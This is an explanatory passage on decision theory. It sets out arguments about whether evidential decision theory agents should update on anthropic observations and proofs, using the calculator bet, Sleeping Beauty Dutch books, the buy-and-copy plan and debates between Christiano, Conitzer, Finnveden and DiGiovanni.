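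Christiano replies that the word "exist" is misused here. If B receives money because of what A would decide, then something in B's world must depend on A's decision, so it is hard to say in what sense A does not exist there. A version of A going through the same reasoning would conclude that it exists, and would apparently be wrong. So the agent who sees "A" can't assume that it is the real one. Another commenter adds in support that such problems can always be read as involving a simulation inside the actual world, usually in the predictor's imagination.

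The reply is most convincing when the predictor simulates the agent's reasoning in detail. A predictor who relied on records of how similar people had chosen would not need to reproduce A's thoughts, so there would be no simulated A who could be mistaken about existing. Christiano says only that these cases are confusing because of how people use "existence", and does not claim to explain what the word means.

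### Does minimal updating change anything?

A commenter on the essay asked what happens to an EDT agent who updates minimally. In a large and random universe like the one Christiano describes, the agent rules out nothing and is "updateless by default".

In a smaller or more predictable universe, the agent does rule out some worlds. This usually doesn't affect its choices, because its act would have changed nothing in those worlds. It does affect them in cases like transparent Newcomb, where the agent stops caring about versions of itself in worlds it has ruled out, even though its disposition affects what they receive. The commenter thought an updateless choice was right in those cases too, and so found the minimal update "unnecessary and strange".

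In the absent-minded driver problem, minimal updating and the prior agree. A driver's road has two identical exits, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second 4, and driving past both 1. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his ex ante expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², which is highest at *p* = 2/3. Under SSA with only his own moments at an exit in the reference class, he divides the probability of each possible journey equally among the exits he reaches on it. A comment on the forum post *CDT=EDT=UDT* shows that when an EDT driver adds these shares back together to calculate his expected payoff, he gets exactly the ex ante value.

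Christiano replied that "exclude worlds where you don't exist" should probably mean excluding worlds where your current decision has no effects. If something in a world is perfectly correlated with your choice, it is unclear in what sense you don't exist there. Updating this way never changes a decision, because the excluded worlds add the same amount to the value of every option.

The commenter agreed, and added that skipping the update would then be simpler. Christiano's version makes minimal updating harmless by giving up the ordinary meaning of "exist". If the word keeps its ordinary meaning, the disagreement about transparent Newcomb remains.

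Another commenter asked whether an agent who sees "no" on a calculator could still rule out every world in which the calculator shows "yes". The answer depends on how one describes a world. DiGiovanni describes worlds only by objective facts, which include that somebody makes a certain observation but not which observer is "I". In Christiano's universe both readings always occur, so on this description seeing "no" doesn't rule out any world.

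The first commenter also tentatively suggested separating two questions: whether you would help a recent copy of yourself who has had one different experience, and whether you would help a version of yourself who seems not to exist. On this view, answering yes to both is reasonable, and a selfish agent might sensibly answer no to both. Someone who would help only the first may be confused about existence, and someone who would help only the second may be confused about personal identity. The distinction shows that much of the dispute over transparent Newcomb lies outside probability theory.

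### Updating on proofs

A commenter asked Christiano whether an EDT agent may still learn mathematics or think of new hypotheses if it shouldn't update on observations. In 2026 another comment on the essay gave an example in which learning from a proof also leads to double counting.

Two mathematical statements, Y1 and Y2, are each true with an independent probability of 50%. X is the statement that both are true, so its probability starts at 25%. Half of your many copies try to prove Y1 and the other half try to prove Y2. Every copy that tries to prove a true statement succeeds, and none has time for a second proof. You prove Y1, which raises the probability of X to 50%. What odds should you accept on X?

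You treat your choice as evidence about the choices of everyone who has proved either statement. If X is true, both groups have found proofs, so all the copies bet and win. If X is false, Y2 is false, so only your half has a proof, and only your half bets and loses. Because twice as many copies bet when X is true, the updating agent accepts odds of up to 2 to 1, at which the expected gain is zero (0.5 × 2 × $1 − 0.5 × 1 × $2 = 0).

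The ex ante calculation covers four equally likely cases. For each pair of copies, one from each group, the totals are:

| Y1 | Y2 | Bettors | Total at 1 to 1 | Total at 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 2 | +$2 | +$2 |
| True | False | 1 | −$1 | −$2 |
| False | True | 1 | −$1 | −$2 |
| False | False | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Average | | | $0 | −$0.50 |

Even odds are fair, and at 2 to 1 each pair loses an average of 50 cents. The proof raised the probability of X, and the agent then counted the extra provers as well.

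A later addition to the comment describes a Dutch book. Before you attempt the proof, a bookmaker offers a bet with a small positive expected value, in which you pay $1 if X is true and receive $1.10 if your own statement is true but X is false. If you find the proof, the bookmaker offers a second bet, in which you receive $0.70 if X is true and pay $1.20 if it is false. A lone bettor would refuse the second bet. The updating EDT agent accepts it, valuing it at 0.5 × 2 × $0.70 − 0.5 × $1.20 = +$0.10 for each pair of copies.

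| Result | First bet | Second bet | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your statement is false | $0 | no offer | $0 |
| X is true | −$1.00 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 |
| Your statement is true, X is false | +$1.10 | −$1.20 | −$0.10 |

The agent can lose but can't gain. Adding an even-money side bet of four cents on finding the proof would turn the first line into a loss too, so the agent would lose in all three.

The comment's author still thinks the argument is somewhat weaker for proofs than for observations. Situations like this one are rarer than those where you have unreliable evidence about a mathematical fact. Another objection to updating EDT, in which an agent plans to copy itself if it wins a lottery, doesn't seem to carry over to proofs. The example also works only if you see your choice as correlated with the choices of people who proved something different.

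A reply to the essay argues that this last condition is the only thing that matters. If Y1 and Y2 are replaced with independent claims about the universe, such as the values of two cosmological constants, and the proofs with decisive experiments, the numbers stay the same, so it makes no difference that the evidence is mathematical. But if you assume your choice is correlated only with the choices of people who proved Y1, the same number of people bet whether X is true or false, and the updating agent won't go beyond even odds.

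Correlation has the opposite effect in the calculator bet. There, the updating agent returns to odds of 99 to 1 if it includes the copies who read "false" and they bet against X. Including more correlated copies removes the double count in this bet but creates it in the previous case, so an agent who updates can't avoid double counting by following a general rule to assume a wide or a narrow set of copies.

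One possible compromise is to update on your own calculations but not on observations. The agent then never has a reason to avoid thinking, but in the two-proofs example it loses money by updating on a calculation. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* proposes treating the two kinds of learning alike, arguing that recognising a mathematical fact is itself an experience. If Omega asks you to pay because some digit of pi is even, you might be a computation of yourself that wrongly believes the digit is even, and your paying might help the version of you in a world where it is odd.

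Finnveden sees a practical difficulty with refusing to update on proofs. People with limited time have no complete and coherent prior to stick to. They produce probabilities when asked, and their answers taken together would be inconsistent. Constructing a prior takes some reasoning, and it isn't clear how to do that reasoning without the updates that cause the trouble.

One participant in the thread replied that any belief an agent needs to use EDT at all must be shared by every agent whose choices are correlated with its own. If your counterpart can use EDT without a proof of Y1, then Y1 can't be one of those beliefs. Finnveden answered that this works only if all correlated agents share the same core beliefs, which would imply that they share a prior. Two agents might start from different sets of sentences, reach different probabilities for Y1 and Y2, and still make the same choices. If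 each worked out its whole prior at the start, no bookmaker could exploit a change of mind, but real agents have to refine their priors as they go.

Another approach, open-minded updatelessness, lets an agent revise its prior without treating the revision as an ordinary update. Jesse Clifton, who helped formulate it, says the revision may come from becoming aware of new possibilities or from reflecting on how to set priors. This would let an agent adopt new hypotheses, but Finnveden finds the proposal hard to evaluate without knowing how awareness is supposed to grow.

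### Theories other than EDT

Any theory that updates and also counts the copies' bets as results of your choice will double count in the calculator case, whether or not it uses conditional probabilities. Functional decision theory (FDT), for example, tells an agent to suppose that its decision procedure gives a different output, and to work out what would follow wherever that procedure runs. An FDT agent that updates on reading "true" and then counts the copies running the procedure on the same input reaches the same limit as an updating EDT agent.

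Clifton nonetheless suggests considering a theory like FDT that still updates. Clifton thinks that the lottery scheme shows a fault in EDT, which chooses acts for the good news they bring, and that FDT would not recommend the scheme. But Clifton doesn't think the updating agent's behaviour in the calculator bet is obviously wrong. Someone who does think it is wrong gains nothing by moving from EDT to a version of FDT that updates, and Finnveden doesn't think FDT is clearly better here.

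The argument can also be used against EDT. Christiano finds the case for EDT compelling, so he keeps the count of copies and gives up updating. A follow-up comment in Finnveden's thread makes the opposite choice look reasonable. The commenter has a better sense of their present beliefs than of their prior, and has become less happy with EDT because it makes bad decisions when it acts on those present beliefs.

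## Sure-loss bets against updating, and the defence of updating

In the calculator bet, an updating EDT agent loses money on average but still wins if X is true. A Dutch book guarantees a loss however things turn out. Briggs built one against a Sleeping Beauty who is a thirder and follows EDT.

### Briggs's Dutch book

On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins $15.20 on heads and loses $14.90 on tails. Each time she wakes, he offers a second bet, which loses $19.90 on heads and wins $5.10 on tails. The stakes follow *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, with the small adjustment that makes each bet attractive set at ten cents.

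The Sunday bet has an expected value of +$0.15, so Beauty accepts it. When she wakes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to win twice if the coin landed tails. She therefore values the second bet at 1/3 × −$19.90 + 2/3 × 2 × $5.10, or about +$0.17, and accepts it whenever it is offered.

| Coin | Sunday bet | Waking bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +$15.20 | −$19.90 | −$4.70 |
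| Tails | −$14.90 | +$10.20 | −$4.70 |

The waking bet risks about $3.90 for every $1 it could win. Judged before the experiment, the most worth risking is $2 per $1, but this Beauty will risk up to $4 when she wakes, so she accepts. A halfer with EDT values the bet at −$4.85 and a thirder with CDT values it at about −$3.23, so both refuse it.

A sure loss counts against Beauty only if the bookmaker knows nothing that she doesn't. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock made this point in 2004 with a deliberately faulty Dutch book, which Conitzer recounts. On Sunday a thirder pays 15 for a ticket worth 30 if the coin lands heads, and on Monday she pays 20 for a ticket worth 30 if it lands tails. She loses 5 either way, but only because the bookmaker knows that it is Monday and offers no bet on Tuesday. If she knew his plan, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday, her probability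 for tails would drop to 1/2, and she would refuse. Briggs's bookmaker needs no such knowledge, since he could sleep, wake and forget along with Beauty and still make every offer.

### Buy and copy

Finnveden's "buy and copy" plan involves no sure loss, but the agent's error is much larger. The agent cares only about how many dollars reach a certain charity. It can donate $10 now or spend the money on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. It can also cheaply make up to 1,000 copies of itself in any state of mind it chooses.

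The plan is for the agent to buy the ticket and make no copies of itself if the ticket loses. If the ticket wins, the agent donates the $100 and then makes 1,000 copies of itself, each in exactly the agent's present state of mind, wondering whether to adopt this plan.

Under SIA, the agent counts the observers who would share its present evidence if it adopted the plan. There are 1,001 of them if the ticket wins and one if it loses, so the probability of winning is

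(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01 / 11 = 0.91.

The agent therefore values the plan at $91 and prefers it to donating $10, although the plan's ex ante value is $1. The copies donate nothing and matter only because planning to make them raises the agent's estimate of its chance of winning. Eleven copies are enough to make the ticket look better than the donation. Minimal updating avoids the mistake because someone has the agent's evidence both if the ticket wins and if it loses. Finnveden now believes that a related scheme, combining copying with a Dutch book, works against SSA.

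DiGiovanni finds this behaviour counterintuitive but no worse than what EDT already recommends in XOR blackmail. There, a perfect predictor sends you a letter demanding money only if either a disaster has struck your house or you will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays because paying proves that the house is safe, even though it does nothing to protect the house. DiGiovanni accepts this because nobody can receive the letter, refuse, and find the house intact. The agent could also commit in advance to refusing.

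In Finnveden's thread, a participant asked whether EDT ever goes wrong by "managing the news" (choosing an act for the good news it brings) except through anthropic updating. Clifton offered XOR blackmail as an arguable example, but it also involves updating. An updateless EDT agent judges the policy of paying as it would before any letter arrives. The policy costs money and doesn't change how often disasters happen, so the agent refuses to pay, just as it refuses the lottery ticket.

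### Two Beauties and a joint account

Minimal updating avoids a sure loss in both of these cases, but not in Conitzer's Dutch book. In that case, two Beauties, White and Black, are psychological twins who cannot communicate. They share a bank account and both want to maximise its balance. Chance determines whether White wakes alone, Black wakes alone, or both wake.

On Sunday the pair accept a bet that wins 22 if only one of them wakes and loses 20 if both do, for an expected value of +1. Each Beauty who wakes may then take a second bet, which wins 9 if both are awake and loses 24 if only she is.

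| Who wakes | Probability | Sunday bet | Bet 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White only | 1/4 | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| Both | 1/2 | −20 | +18 | −2 |
| Black only | 1/4 | +22 | −24 | −2 |

When White wakes, she rules out the possibility that only Black is awake, so the probability that both are awake rises to 2/3. She also takes her own choice as evidence of Black's. Accepting bet 2 then seems worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4. Black reasons the same way, and together they complete a sure loss of 2. Ex ante, the policy of accepting bet 2 is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3.

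Minimal updating allows White to exclude the world where only Black wakes, because nobody in that world has White's evidence. But Black's acceptance would cost 24 there. White therefore counts Black's bet only where it wins, which Conitzer calls "a biased selection". This can't happen in the original Sleeping Beauty problem, because everyone whose choice matches Beauty's also shares her evidence, so the worlds she excludes contain none of their bets.

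An updateless White keeps all three possibilities at their prior probabilities, gets −3 and refuses the bet. The commenter who had found minimal updating "unnecessary and strange" in response to Christiano's essay welcomed this case as a cleaner reason for EDT agents not to update on observations at all. The two-proofs example has the same structure, with proofs in place of awakenings.

One version of SSA avoids the sure loss in the two-person case, but not in Conitzer's main version. If the reference class contains only the Beauties' awakenings, every observer has White's evidence when she wakes alone, but only half do when both wake. The probability that both are awake is then 1/2, and she refuses the bet. Conitzer's main version has a single Beauty who always wakes twice and forgets the first awakening. A white room and a black room replace the two people, and a grey room, where nobody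 offers her a bet, replaces staying asleep. Half of her awakenings are now in the white room in every world she hasn't excluded, so the probability that she wakes in both the white and black rooms is 2/3 again. She could lower it by leaving grey awakenings out of the reference class, but that is hard to justify except by pointing to the bets.

She could also deny that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If you see Kim being kind to someone on her left, you expect her to be kind to people on her right too. If doubt remained, a neurological examination could show Beauty that the colour of the room doesn't influence the decision-making part of her brain. The link needn't be perfect, since White accepts bet 2 as long as her accepting raises the probability that Black accepts by more than a third.

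A CDT agent counts only her own bet, values it at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, and refuses. Conitzer therefore treats the case as "a serious blow" to EDT, while Christiano's supporters can blame updating. Giving up either EDT or updating prevents the loss, so the case doesn't settle which is at fault. It does support Finnveden's remark in the 2026 thread that an updating EDT agent can do worse than a CDT agent, as well as missing gains open to an updateless one.

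### Committing in advance

DiGiovanni defends updating without disputing the arithmetic of Briggs's bets. The defence starts from the fact that EDT ranks only the acts available to the agent. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, one available act is to adopt a policy for the whole experiment. Having observed nothing yet, she sees that the two bets together guarantee a loss and commits to taking only the first, so no bookmaker can exploit her.

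If she can't bind herself, she wakes up believing that tails has a probability of 2/3, and DiGiovanni argues that she should then take the waking bet whatever she did on Sunday. DiGiovanni similarly argues that in counterfactual mugging, an agent who hears of the problem beforehand should commit to paying, but someone "born into" it, who has already seen heads, should keep the $100.

One objection is that Beauty hardly believes in 2/3 if she would commit to acting on something else. DiGiovanni replies that Beauty uses the belief whenever she has a decision to make, and that a person bound by a policy no longer has a decision to make. Another opponent may hold, as a basic principle, that choices should be optimal ex ante. DiGiovanni can't prove this principle wrong but sees no motivation for it, because the world in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist".

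That reply fits counterfactual mugging better than it fits Briggs's case. In the mugging, someone who has seen heads knows that tails didn't happen. Beauty wakes without knowing how the coin landed, so nobody is asking her to make a sacrifice for an outcome she knows didn't happen. She and her Sunday self disagree only about how much weight to give two open possibilities. Anyone who can't commit in advance also still faces the loss. On Sunday the waking bet has an expected value of −$4.85, so Beauty would pay up to $4.85 to stop herself from accepting it.

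DiGiovanni finds a precedent in the philosopher Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality", the view that we should judge a person at each moment separately. Several people can act in ways that predictably leave them all worse off without any of them being irrational, and Hedden sees no important difference between several people and one person at several times. Conitzer also compares the two cases and concedes that a joint loss by two agents is weaker evidence of irrationality than a loss by one. But unlike the players in the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, White and Black want exactly the same thing, so a conflict of interest can't explain their loss.

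*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a paper on games whose players forget what they once knew, argues that AI systems and teams should evaluate each act ex ante, by its effect on the expected payoff of the whole game, even when they can choose only for the situation they are in. Ex ante evaluation also avoids a technical problem. An agent that calculates from its present situation needs beliefs about being in situations that its strategy never reaches, and the formula for its expected utility can then involve division by zero.

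### If most agents stop updating

A commenter on DiGiovanni's post asks what will happen once agents can modify themselves. You might expect your future self to act against your present preferences, either because it updates or because it cares specially about itself. You don't want to fix its choices now, since it will know more and have more computing power, so the sensible course is to make yourself updateless and impartial. If most agents do this, agents who no longer update will make most of the decisions in the universe. The commenter finds it strange that updating should be correct if almost nobody does it.

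DiGiovanni accepts that agents should modify themselves in this way, but only with respect to the prior they hold when they do it. They can still update on everything they learned before then. Future agents won't update, because their predecessors bound them not to. DiGiovanni has no such predecessor and so can reasonably update.

The commenter answers that people don't follow a fixed decision theory that would determine which prior to use. Suppose you resolve today to adopt today's prior if you ever become convinced of updatelessness. When that happens, you might think that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen if you had known about the idea, and adopt your fifteen-year-old self's prior instead. DiGiovanni replies that not adopting that earlier prior would be a mistake only from the fifteen-year-old's point of view. Another commenter asks instead whether you would want your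 ten-year-old self to be able to lock in your choices.

The popularity of self-modification is therefore weak evidence against updating, because it follows from the value of commitments, which DiGiovanni already grants. But the exchange does expose a gap in the updateless view, which requires people to calculate from a prior but doesn't specify how far back they should look for it.

### The red-jacket bet

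DiGiovanni also argues that anyone who judges beliefs by ex ante results has no reason to favour minimal updating. Minimal updating gives the ex ante optimum when the people who share your evidence are exactly those who choose as you do, and you care about their payoffs as much as your own. The first condition fails in Conitzer's case, where people with different evidence choose alike, and may fail in the red-jacket bet, where people with the same evidence may choose differently.

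In that bet, one of ten people wears red if a coin lands heads, and all ten do if it lands tails. Anyone in red is offered a bet that wins $(1 + *C*) on heads and loses $1 on tails. Judged before the coin is tossed, a policy of accepting loses money on average whenever *C* is below 9.

Let *q* be the amount by which your accepting raises the probability that each other person in red accepts. An impartial EDT agent counts 1 + 9*q* losses on tails. If it updates minimally, its probability of heads stays at 1/2 and it accepts once *C* exceeds 9*q*. If it follows SIA, it considers tails ten times as likely as heads and accepts once *C* exceeds 9 + 90*q*.

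| *q* | Threshold with minimal updating | Threshold with SIA | Ex ante threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| 1 | 9 | 99 | 9 |

With *q* at 0.5 and *C* at 5, the minimal updater values the bet at +$0.25 and accepts, although a policy of accepting loses the ten people a total of $2 on average. An updater who uses SIA makes the opposite mistake and turns down good bets.

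DiGiovanni notes that an agent who leaves the probability of heads alone, skipping even the minimal update, still makes this mistake if it counts only the people whose choices follow its own. To get 9, it has to evaluate the policy from before the jackets appear and include its own 90% chance of not wearing one on heads. Correlation then multiplies the expected gains and losses by the same factor, so it cancels out. When the copies are imperfect, Christiano's advice to calculate from the prior therefore needs to mean choosing a whole policy.

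A commenter objects that a flaw in one theory doesn't justify adding flaws to another. The objection is fair if the red-jacket bet is meant to vindicate SIA, but DiGiovanni claims only that ex ante results don't single out minimal updating as the right way to form beliefs. The bet supports that claim, but it is no argument against choosing policies updatelessly.

### Beliefs, values and purple paint

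The double count harms only agents who follow EDT and care about others in their position. DiGiovanni argues that if it were a reason not to update, your beliefs about the world would have to depend on your decision theory and on how altruistic you are. Someone unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct would have to update by some intermediate amount. DiGiovanni calls this "bizarrely ad hoc" and knows of no other subject on which beliefs should depend on values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has expressed similar surprise that people adjust their beliefs to bet a certain way when they could simply bet that way.

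A commenter agrees that the arrangement is ad hoc and concludes that updating, EDT or both must be wrong. The commenter compares the problem to mixing purple paint. One recipe adds red before blue and another adds it after. Both work, but nobody would combine them by adding red twice. Similarly, one can count Beauty's extra awakening on tails in the probability, as SIA does, or in the payoff, as EDT does, but counting it in both gives the wrong odds.

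DiGiovanni answers that the recipes share a purpose, while SIA is a theory of what to believe and EDT is a theory of what to do. The analogy also assumes that the right colour is the ex ante optimum, which is the point in dispute. DiGiovanni asks what standard makes some odds correct, and adds that no principled way of forming beliefs guarantees that an EDT agent will count the awakenings exactly once. The commenter replies that correct odds are those that systematically lead to winning.

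Much of this dispute disappears if an agent can choose by probabilities that differ from its beliefs. DiGiovanni observes that an updateless EDT agent acts the same way whichever anthropic rule shapes its beliefs. Beauty can be a thirder about the coin and still refuse the waking bet because she chooses by the prior. The charge of tailoring beliefs to values then applies to people who adopt minimal updating for the sake of its bets, but not to someone who merely chooses from the prior. The charge also has less force against Christiano, because he takes "belief" in the ordinary sense to mean the odds an agent ends up with. In the calculator bet, those odds are 99 to 1 for both an altruist with EDT and a lone bettor.

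### Can we choose an update rule on its merits?

If choice is separated from belief, the question remains why anyone should hold beliefs that don't guide action. DiGiovanni regards beliefs as basic to being an agent, and asks whether you would give up on having reasonable beliefs if you faced only one decision in your life and could not be Dutch-booked. DiGiovanni also sketches how the kind of principle used to help select a prior could be used to select an update rule.

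The probability that I observe *x* in world *w* depends on how likely I was to exist in *w*, and on how likely I was, given that I exist there, to be one of the observers who see *x*. Suppose I was equally likely to be any of the *n* observers in *w*, of whom *n*ₓ see *x*. Then

P(I observe *x* | *w*) = P(I exist | *w*) × *n*ₓ / *n*.

If I was bound to exist in any suitable world, the first factor is 1 and the result is SSA with all observers in the reference class. If my chance of existing was proportional to *n*, the *n* cancels and the result is SIA. Minimal updating rejects the earlier step of treating me as a random draw from the observers, because on that view I could only have been the one I am. Christiano could accept the SIA or SSA formula as a guide to what "you" should expect to see and still deny that it belongs in an impartial agent's calculation.

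A commenter complains that DiGiovanni merely assumes the random draw after admitting that the alternative has some merit. DiGiovanni does offer the random draw only as a plausible view, on which "I" refers to a first-person perspective that could have belonged to any observer. The derivation shows what a believer in SIA or SSA has to accept, and it motivates these rules without appealing to betting, but it gives someone who rejects the random draw no reason to change their mind.

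### Verdicts and reasons

DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, objects more broadly to the method behind such cases. People often start with a strong intuition about what to do in a problem and then look for a theory that agrees with it. But the verdict that you should choose an act is only a claim that you have good reasons to choose it, so it can't be one of those reasons. An intuition about a case can help you find possible reasons, which you should then judge on their own merits.

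The post applies this to news management. Most people feel that it is a mistake to choose an act for the news it brings, but also that they should cooperate with an exact copy of themselves in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which looks like news management too. Someone who can't find a relevant difference, and who finds the independent case for EDT strong enough, may have to accept news management. By this standard, the absurdity of "buy and copy" is a reason to look for a flaw in the plan, but it doesn't refute the plan.

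DiGiovanni suspects that the same reasoning undermines most Dutch book arguments. These arguments are directed at a pattern of choices across several situations, and they don't show anything wrong with the beliefs or values behind any single choice. An agent can avoid the pattern by making commitments. *How to not do decision theory backwards* argues that this isn't ad hoc, because the agent's present beliefs and values already support making them.

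A strong intuition might still reflect good reasons that nobody has put into words. DiGiovanni grants this but thinks people get too little feedback on such intuitions to trust them, and hasn't seen anyone offer a track record of their success.

The argument works best against someone who rejects odds of 9,801 to 1 only because they seem absurd. Christiano and Conitzer also identify a fault within a single choice. Christiano objects to the double count, and Conitzer objects that White includes Black's bet only in the world where it wins. That second objection would hold even if nobody had offered the Sunday bet. DiGiovanni replies to Christiano that the probability of a world and the extent of your influence in it are separate considerations, and that a good decision accounts for both. White could similarly reply to Conitzer that she is awake, so the world in which only Black wakes is not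 the actual one.
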